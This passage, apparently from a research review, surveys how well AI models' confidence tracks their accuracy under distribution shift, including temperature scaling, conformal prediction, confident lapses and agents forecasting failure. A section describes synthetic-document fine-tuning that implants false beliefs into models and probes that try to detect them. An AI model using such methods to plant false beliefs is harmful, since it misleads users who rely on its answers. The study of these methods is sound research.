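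This correction works only if the agent is still as good at recognising its failures. Suppose failures on the harder projects are also harder to notice, so the agent gives 90% confidence to eight in ten failed fixes. It then rates 84% of all fixes at 90%, and the same equation gives a base rate of 88%. The correction would raise the agent's 90% confidence to 94%, although only 43% of the fixes it rates at 90% work.

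### Corrections fitted before the change

The most common correction is *temperature scaling*. A model computes a raw score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number T, the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme if T is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. On a yes-or-no question with T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%, and 90% becomes 75%. Developers choose the T that fits a set of cases with known answers, then apply it to every later case.

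In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty work when test data differ from training data. They trained neural networks to classify images, newsgroup posts and clicks on advertisements, then altered the test data step by step. They rotated handwritten digits, applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five intensities each, and randomly replaced some of the categories in the advertising data.

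Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated with every method tested as the test data shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data and under slight shift, but fell behind other methods as the shift increased. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

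*Ensembles*, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Separately trained networks may disagree about an unusual case, which makes their average less confident. But Johnson and colleagues found with scrambled images that confidence doesn't always drop in such cases.

Temperature scaling can fail in the same way on newer models that are much larger than the networks of 2019. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tested it on Qwen2-VL-2B, the model whose stated confidence barely changed as images got worse. The task was to identify dishes in photographs from four options. On clean photographs the model was underconfident, stating about 90% confidence when it was right 99% of the time. The best temperature was therefore 0.5, which turns 90% into about 99%. On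 the darkest photographs, where the model was right only 22% of the time, the same temperature made it more overconfident by turning its stated 87% into about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

The model's internal confidence detected errors well in most conditions, but it also failed on the darkest photographs. Accuracy there was 77 percentage points lower than on clean photographs, but internal confidence was only about six points lower. The AUROC was 0.62, with a confidence interval that included chance. A second model, SmolVLM, failed in the same condition, with 42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54. The good results also rest on few errors. Qwen2-VL-2B's AUROC of 0.92 on clean photographs depends on a single mistake, because the model got 99 of 100 right. The study recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model, rather than relying on the model's confidence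 afterwards.

A single temperature can also worsen calibration when different groups of cases need opposite corrections. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied a model that picks an answer from a list of options. It was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by five points on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall ECE, which was 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, while fitting a separate temperature for each group reduced the average ECE within groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

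Those separate temperatures transferred only partly to new data. They improved calibration for 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions were a random sample from the same datasets, but for only 21 when the questions came from a dataset left out of the fitting. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so real data may differ more from the fitting data. Khan and Misri also cite a 2026 study by Santillana in which a triage model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data drifted over time.

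### Moving between languages and subjects

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested how well a correction transfers when there are no correct answers to fit it to. Their method instead has the model answer each practice question twice and records only whether the two answers agree. It fits a rising curve to these records to estimate how often an answer with a given token probability will match a second attempt, and reports that rate as the confidence. A variant replaces the token probability with a score learned from the model's activations.

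They fitted both versions on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested them on another group, with eight languages in all. The learned score had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities. They also fitted the corrections on one dataset and applied them to another of the same kind, using two mathematics datasets and three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average ECE with and without a change of dataset.

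| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Facts, same dataset | Facts, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| 100 fresh samples per question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

In mathematics, correcting the token probabilities more than halved the error on the dataset used for fitting but increased it on the other dataset. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the datasets. On factual questions, the correction still helped on a different dataset, though less. Sampling 100 answers to each new question remained well calibrated, probably because this method measures consistency directly instead of relying on a curve fitted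 to other data. However, it takes 100 times as much compute as a single answer and, like the other methods based on output consistency, can't detect a false belief that the model expresses consistently.

Discrimination and calibration can also fail separately. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model's answers to French questions were right, then used it on five other languages. Discrimination tended to fall more the more a language differed from French. Calibration depended more on the gap between the model's accuracy in the new language and its accuracy in French, as in the base-rate example.

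Two of their results for Qwen3 8B show the contrast. On Japanese trivia, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on Japanese. On Russian exam questions, its AUROC was 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on Russian, but its ECE was 0.42, compared with 0.14. The model's accuracy on the exam questions was 27% in French and 22% in Russian. A drop that small can hardly explain such a large calibration error, so the relation between activations and correctness must also have changed.

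### Conformal prediction when the settings change

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single confidence score. It has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee also depends on stable conditions. A standard version for multiple-choice questions, with a 90% target, works as follows.

1. Take 99 questions with known answers. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
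2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, output every option whose own score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and the set then contains the right answer. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets. A set with several options serves as a flag. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the questions were equally likely to come in any order.

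In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model the same and changed only how they ran the model. They varied the temperature applied to the model's scores and the *quantization*, the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers. Operators often change the temperature to adjust the model's style and the quantization to save memory.

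Eight small language models ran on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Their answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same settings. That fell to an average of 63.9% when the threshold came from one of the other eleven combinations of settings, and to an average of 50.8% with the worst combination for each model.

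For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives 60% to a wrong option and 20% each to the right option and another wrong one. All three pass the 15% threshold, so the set contains the right answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 82%, 9% and 9%. Only the first wrong option now passes, so the set looks like a confident answer.

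Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, one of four datasets, and low temperatures were the most sensitive setting. On CommonsenseQA, mismatched settings lowered average coverage from 91% to 83%, while on a dataset of phone commands it stayed within a few points of the target. The loss on MMLU-Pro was almost the same when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all the precision levels, so temperature probably matters more than precision here. They could restore the coverage by finding a threshold for every combination of settings and using the most cautious one. This makes the sets larger and works only for the settings tested.

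A method can also be too cautious to be useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used a related method to decide which questions a model should answer. When the researchers moved it from one set of open-ended questions to another, the model answered none of the new questions. The paper concludes that such methods need labelled examples from the new domain.

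### Why unfamiliar cases are the hard ones

People most need an honest agent's doubts to reveal its errors in unfamiliar cases, but nobody can confirm that the doubts do so without outcomes from those cases. Once enough outcomes are available, the correction is easy to refit. Khan and Misri needed only about ten labelled questions per group to fit a useful temperature. But when an agent attempts its first few database migrations, no such record exists yet, and the developer has to rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

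Choosing the method that did best on familiar cases may not help either. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial texts. The confidence scores of an encoder, an older type of model, detected errors very well on familiar text (AUROC 0.92), but the AUROC fell to about 0.62 on news and tweets. A small generative model started lower, at 0.80, but fell only to 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. Under both shifts, the answers with the highest confidence were no longer the most accurate.

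The losses are often partial, however. The generative model kept a useful signal, and so did the French probe in many of the other languages. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B (adapted the already trained model to a task) on easy science questions and reports that its method kept the model well calibrated on harder science questions and on common-sense ones. *CALIBER* and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) report that confidence trained into a model can also carry over from mathematics to factual questions, though less well when the change is large.

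Scale may help too, but the evidence is mixed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites research by Wiles and colleagues, who found that larger models and larger training datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues saw no such benefit from doubling the width of their image networks, but they didn't give the wider networks more data. Training on much of the internet at least exposes a model to more kinds of cases, so fewer of those it meets later will be new to it.

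### Can a model tell that a case is unfamiliar?

If a model could recognise unfamiliar cases, it could lower its confidence in them without knowing how accurate it was. But being unsure of an answer is different from recognising that the question is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. If an aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier will label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

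In a test of 14 image classifiers, each threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of images from unfamiliar sources passed too. More training data doesn't remove the problem for methods that measure a model's uncertainty about what it has learned. With enough images of cats and dogs, that measured uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though the classifier could still be shown an aeroplane. Larger models learned more of the features needed to recognise images as unfamiliar, but the improvement with size was slow.

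Coping with change also conflicts with detecting it. Developers want a classifier's output to stay the same when a lens is slightly blurred. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

Language models do better at recognising facts they don't know. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown, meaning the model rarely or never answered correctly in eight attempts. For three of the models, the researchers trained a probe on activations from before the answer began. The probes separated known from unknown facts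 with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, and neither question length nor topic popularity could explain this.

Much of this signal doesn't reach the user. Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of the unknown facts when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% when asked in English. The probe also had an easier task than an agent would, because the test left out weakly known facts and drew its questions from the same collection as the training examples. The test therefore doesn't show that the probe would detect ignorance in a new field.

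A separate detector may recognise novelty better than the model's own confidence does. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026), such a detector distinguished known concepts from new ones with an AUROC of 0.966. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618 and its token probabilities 0.292, so the token probabilities were usually higher for new concepts, including invented ones, than for known ones.

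Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some shifts. If a payment provider changes its rules, the developer's request and the shop's code look the same as before, but the right answer has changed. To notice this, the agent would need information from outside the task, such as the provider's new rules.

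## Can a model detect a false belief that it holds firmly?

A model can often tell when it is guessing, but there is little evidence that it can detect a firmly held false belief without outside information. Suppose the shop's payment server can take sixty seconds to reply, but the coding agent writes code that assumes it takes at most thirty. This error could have three causes, each of which leaves different traces.

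| Error | What happened | Asked again in the same words | Asked in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | The agent never learned the limit and picked a plausible number | Answers usually vary | Answers usually vary |
| Misconception | The agent learned "thirty seconds" from outdated tutorials | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
| Lapse | The agent knows the limit is sixty seconds but writes thirty | Often the same wrong answer | Often the right answer |

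When a model guesses, it usually shows some doubt because it has no strong reason to prefer one answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In a lapse, the model still contains the right answer, so its activations or its answers to other questions may show signs of the error. A misconception may produce no such signs, since the model learned it in the same way as it learned true things.

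### When a familiar name hides a guess

Models make some guesses without any sign of doubt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers a question or declines. One group of *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to match a concept, promotes replies such as "I can't answer that" and appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Anthropic called this counter-intuitive, since language models are better known for answering too readily.

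Features that represent familiar people and topics suppress the model's default of declining to answer. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression is strong and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default remains active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

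The same mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined the same request about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers inhibited these strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy request too. The model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. If this is common, models should most often guess without flagging it when a subject is well known but they lack a particular detail, such as the time limit of a popular payment provider.

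This explanation is probably incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to use interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Confident errors despite the right knowledge

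A lapse is more surprising than a guess because the model can produce the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of trivia questions to look for lapses that models make with high certainty.

1. Find questions that the model can answer. The model answers each question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. It counts as knowing the answer only if it is right every time.
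2. Ask again with different text in front of the question. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob only need to pass a test, and the text contains a few typos. A wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge.
3. Measure how certain the model was of the wrong answer. The researchers used the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers and measures how widely they spread over different meanings.

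An answer counted as certain if it was above the threshold that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. This made the threshold strict, but 10% to 40% of the errors were still above it.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), measured how common such errors are. It sorted errors by whether the model knew the answer and whether it was certain. In the six-answer test, the three models rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. They were right all six times on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and wrong all six times on about 30%. On the Natural Questions dataset, the figures were about 32% and 63%.

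When the prompt changed, the models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they knew the answers to. This happened even with prompts that asked for accuracy. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Under realistic prompts, the models were certain of between 9% and 43% of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These figures suggest that a model is certain of a wrong answer on roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions it knows the answer to. That share is small, but checking for low confidence would not flag any of these errors.

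Larger size did not help in these tests, where errors by Gemma-2-27B were about as certain as those by the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more so. The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as an assistant, is less clear. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. But tuning also made the model more certain of its right answers. When each model had its own certainty threshold, the share of certain errors, measured by token probability, rose with tuning from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA and fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions.

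#### Finding lapses from the inside

If the model has the right answer, researchers should be able to bring it out without giving the model new information. Simhi and colleagues tested this with *steering*. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between lapses and ignorance, although steering left most of the supposed lapses uncorrected.

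The researchers compared error-prevention methods by the share of high-certainty lapses each one caught. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on these lapses. Probes trained on the model's activations did better, and a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty lapses did best, although it improved on existing methods by only 1% to 5%. Probes trained with one style of prompt worked almost as well with others. A lapse can therefore be detectable from the activations even when the model's output shows no doubt.

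Rewording the question should also help detect firmly held false beliefs. Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions with the child prompt and with the Alice and Bob prompt. The errors it made with high certainty, measured by token probability, overlapped by 27% between the two prompts. Random sets of its errors overlapped by only 4%, so the high-certainty errors aren't just noise, but most of them still occurred with only one of the two prompts.

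The researchers provoked these errors deliberately, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes. Both studies also set aside misconceptions. In *HACK*, when a model is certain of a wrong answer and doesn't know the right one, it may have learned a falsehood or confidently fabricated the answer, and the six-answer test can't distinguish the two.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

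Models may be able to learn to report their firm errors even if they can't do so by default. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, then examined what the models had learned. The questions covered academic subjects such as law and physics (from MMLU-Pro), medicine (from MedMCQA) and arithmetic. Each had four or ten options, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers tested the models on whole topics left out of training. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 subjects such as surgery and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease.

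They compared the models' confidence with two quantities. A model's *accuracy* on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is how strongly its probabilities concentrate on any one option, right or wrong. With M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M,

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_M ln p_M)

H is the entropy of the answers. It is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when the model puts all its probability on one option. A is the right answer in these four-option examples.

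| A (right) | B | C | D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first and last rows have the same output consistency, but the model is nearly always right in the first and nearly always wrong in the last. A model that can detect its firm errors should have high confidence in the first row and low confidence in the last.

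Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. The researchers then added a numerical output to each model and trained the model to make this number match its accuracy on the training questions. On the held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of this increase may come from the switch from asking for an estimate in words to reading one from inside the model. Still, training improved the estimates for every model and dataset.

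#### The U-shaped curve

A serious failure doesn't show up in the average. Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy on the held-out medical questions for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, and the points formed a U. Confidence was high where the model was nearly always right and lower where it was right about half the time. But it was also high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, so that its accuracy was close to zero.

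The points were close to a straight line when confidence was plotted against output consistency instead. Confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The researchers had trained the model to predict its accuracy, but on these questions it had mostly learned to report how consistent its answers were.

The model also never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although it did worse than chance on many questions. This makes sense if it couldn't recognise the errors. To predict 1% in the last row of the table, the model would need some indication that B was wrong. If it used that information when answering, it would no longer choose B.

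The U-shape is even compatible with good calibration. Suppose a model gives one option 97% on each of 1,000 questions, that option is right on 800 of them, and the model has no way to distinguish the other 200. Its best prediction is then about a 78% chance of being right on every question. That prediction is as well calibrated as the confidence of the assistant that reported 80% for everything, and equally useless for choosing which answers to check.

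#### When confidence follows accuracy

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. On held-out multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). These problems resembled the training set, which included harder multiplications, and additions and subtractions with numbers of the same size. The held-out medical and academic topics differed much more from the training topics.

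Yax and colleagues tested each trained model on all the datasets to see whether this similarity mattered. The last column below shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with output consistency, so a positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
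| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. Confidence was nearer to accuracy on questions close to the training data and nearer to output consistency on more distant ones.

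The models began to follow output consistency early in training, and this carried over to every dataset. Later, they learned how accurate they were on the training questions and similar ones. Yax and colleagues compare the first to introspection and the second to learning from one's track record. A track record on surgery questions doesn't show which of the model's beliefs about the skin are false.

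The extra output was at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are easy to read, so it may have copied them. To check, the researchers retrained every model with the output in the middle of the network. Confidence on the academic and medical questions still followed output consistency to about the same degree, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. The models evidently compute something close to output consistency well before they produce an answer.

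The study has clear limits. All ten models are small, and the researchers compressed them to 4-bit precision. Multiple-choice questions without reasoning steps also differ greatly from an agent's work, because an agent can break a problem into parts, look things up and test its answer. Output consistency had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, so it would help a user find many of a model's guesses, but it misses the errors that the model holds firmly.

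### Why asking the model again doesn't help

Repeated sampling has the same weakness because it measures output consistency. If a model gives a wrong option 97% probability, there is a 98% chance that it will choose that option in at least 18 of 20 samples. Semantic entropy misses these errors for the same reason. In Simhi and colleagues' comparison of certainty-based methods, sampling left the largest share of errors unflagged.

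Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 abstain if its two answers disagreed, and nearly a third of its wrong answers remained. This gives a rough idea of how much the problem matters for stronger models. Some of the remaining wrong answers were probably guesses that happened to match, and others were errors GPT-5 would have repeated many times.

Rewording the question is a better test because it can expose lapses. But an agent that learned the wrong time limit from tutorials will probably give the same limit however the developer words the question.

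### Are firm errors undetectable from the inside?

Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. A model can directly access only its own beliefs, not the truth. Because its training text contains falsehoods, it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal. The best available evidence that an answer is right is then how well it agrees with the model's own beliefs. The researchers note that people may be in a similar position, citing Caziot and Mamassian (2021), who found that people's confidence in what they saw reflected self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

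Yax and colleagues also give an informal argument about capacity. Suppose a system can store n bits and uses m of them for knowledge. A full description of the limits of its knowledge has to fit in the remaining n − m bits, but it must also cover those bits. They compare this to a map that has to include a complete drawing of itself. This may rule out perfect self-knowledge, but an agent can flag errors without it, because a belief such as "my citations are often wrong" takes very little space to store.

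The main argument is stronger, but it assumes that the model can judge a belief only by how firmly it holds it. The arithmetic results show one exception. After training on enough graded answers to similar problems, the models could give low confidence to answers they produced consistently but wrongly. However, the grades came from outside the models. In multicalibration terms, the grades helped the models identify groups of questions on which they were overconfident.

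A model could also notice that a belief conflicts with its other beliefs. If the coding agent believes the server always replies within thirty seconds but also remembers a support ticket about a reply that took fifty, one of these beliefs must be wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, but it gives the agent a reason to check. This works only if the agent compares the two beliefs and its other beliefs don't contain the same mistake.

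#### Experiments with implanted beliefs

Researchers can test this by giving a model a false belief and then challenging it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For each of 24 false claims, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained another model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents, implanting one claim at a time. Some claims were about recent events. Others were technical, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic science, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

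The models applied most of these beliefs beyond direct questions. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers also challenged the beliefs directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. The models mostly kept the implanted beliefs in both tests, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods, and often tried to persuade the second model instead.

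Contradictions did expose some of the blatant falsehoods. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. A developer could use this method by asking an agent to criticise its own assumptions as if someone else had written them. But when the falsehoods were more plausible, models usually failed to find the error even in this test.

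Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether that knowledge contradicted anything else it knew. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes and still chose 450°F. Models switched between the true claim and the false one during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When they did, they usually switched to the true claim if the falsehood was blatant, but to the false one if it was plausible.

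Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question their deeply held beliefs, and that future training might change this. Increasing model size alone probably won't, since among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

The way the beliefs formed also raises a concern about agents that learn from unreliable text. The models acquired the more plausible beliefs even when every training document opened with a notice that it was false. The same models could easily recognise that such documents were false when asked directly, but they apparently didn't use this ability during training.

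These experiments don't directly measure calibration. The researchers recorded whether an answer agreed with the false claim or the true one and discarded ambiguous answers, so the results don't show how often a model hedged. Thousands of documents about one claim may also produce a different kind of belief than scattered mistakes on the internet do.

#### Signs inside the model

Even if a model defends a false belief, its activations might show that something is wrong. Slocum and colleagues first tested this with ordinary "truth" probes, which were trained on general knowledge to separate true statements from false ones. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, these probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

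A more demanding test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers trained probes to find any consistent difference between false and true claims, then tested them on a claim left out of training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successes may not reflect doubt, because the probes seem to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

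In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for doubt in another way. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words should appear more often when a model repeats something it takes to be false. In the original Qwen3-8B, they appeared when the prompt contained a false claim. In a model with an implanted belief, they also appeared for other false claims, but not for the implanted one.

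Sutradhar and Roger then trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim stated in the prompt, so that the model would accept any new claim presented in the same way. With 10,000 training claims, it acted on new ones in 86% of simple tests without attributing them to the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. The lens again showed little sign of disbelief. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it was more likely to give up these beliefs than those from fine-tuning on a single claim. Finding no internal doubt therefore doesn't prove that a belief will withstand a challenge.

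#### New evidence

In the debates, the challenge came from another model's arguments, but an agent can also run a test. A late reply from the real payment server would be strong evidence against a thirty-second limit, however sure the agent was. A result that is very unlikely under the agent's beliefs can show that something is wrong even if the agent doesn't yet know what, as with the coin that matched neither hypothesis in the Bayesian agent's prior.

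A firm belief also gives the agent little reason to check it. Suppose a check takes one minute and an uncaught error wastes four. An agent that is 97% confident expects a check to save only 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 minutes, so by its own estimate it should skip the check, even when the belief is false and the check would have corrected it.

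## Do agents know when they are failing at a task?

Agents often don't know when they are failing. In a test on hard coding problems in early 2026, agents predicted success two to three and a half times as often as they achieved it, and were almost as confident about the tasks they failed as about the ones they completed. Agents do better in some other kinds of work, but forecasting the outcome of a task is generally harder than judging a single answer, because the agent has to predict its own later actions and how files, programs and websites will respond to them.

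*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents to make such forecasts, defines what they should aim at. At step t, the agent's confidence cₜ should satisfy

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Y = 1 if the whole task ends in success. The target is not whether the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many workable routes and often no single right next step.

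### How small errors add up

Suppose a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The agent believes each step is 99% reliable, but the true figure is 97%.

| Steps | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

If an agent is 99% confident in each step but right only 97% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02. That would look excellent for single steps, but over 50 steps the agent would overestimate its chance of getting them all right by 39 percentage points. The error is also hard to detect in advance, because distinguishing 97% from 99% with reasonable confidence would require grading roughly 300 steps.

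Perfect calibration on single steps wouldn't solve the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that it doesn't carry over to whole tasks, in part because agents retry failed actions and change their plans, so one failed step needn't ruin the task. Suppose an agent gives each of 50 steps a 97% chance and is exactly right. Its chance of completing the task could be

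- 22%, if failures are independent and any one of them is fatal
- 74%, if failures are independent but the agent notices and repairs four in five of them
- 97%, if all the failures fall in the same 3% of tasks, for example because a server is down and nothing works.

The agent therefore has to forecast both how often it will make mistakes and how well it will recover from them. Recovery depends heavily on feedback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents tend not to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because error messages and failed tests reveal them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes more often, but get less feedback and stay stuck. The shop's coding agent would probably have recovered from a typing error, because the tests would have failed. The tests didn't reveal the problem with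 the slow payment server, because they used a simulated server that replied at once.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

Agents often compare several plans and carry out the one with the highest estimated chance of success. This makes them overconfident in that plan even if their estimates are right on average, because the plan that looks best is more likely than the others to be overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

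Suppose an agent's possible plans have true chances of success that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The agent's estimates of these chances are too low as often as too high, and their errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the averages for the plan the agent chooses, assuming both the true chances and the errors are normally distributed.

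| Plans compared | Estimated success | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 85% | 68% |

Comparing more plans improves the one the agent chooses. But the agent's estimate of that plan's chance of success rises twice as fast as the true chance, so the agent becomes more overconfident as it compares more plans.

An agent with a correct posterior avoids this. In the example, half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so the agent should move each estimate halfway back towards 50%. An estimate of 72% becomes 61%, which is the true average for the plan with the highest estimate out of ten. The correction doesn't change the order of the plans, so the agent chooses the same plan but no longer expects too much from it.

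The general argument is short. Let D be all the information the agent has, qᵢ the true chance of success of plan i, and vᵢ = E[qᵢ | D] the agent's estimate. The agent chooses a plan using only D, so the fact that it chose that plan adds nothing to D. For the chosen plan, whose values are q* and v*,

E[q* − v*] = E[E[q* − v* | D]] = 0

so the agent is right on average about the plans it carries out, however many it compares.

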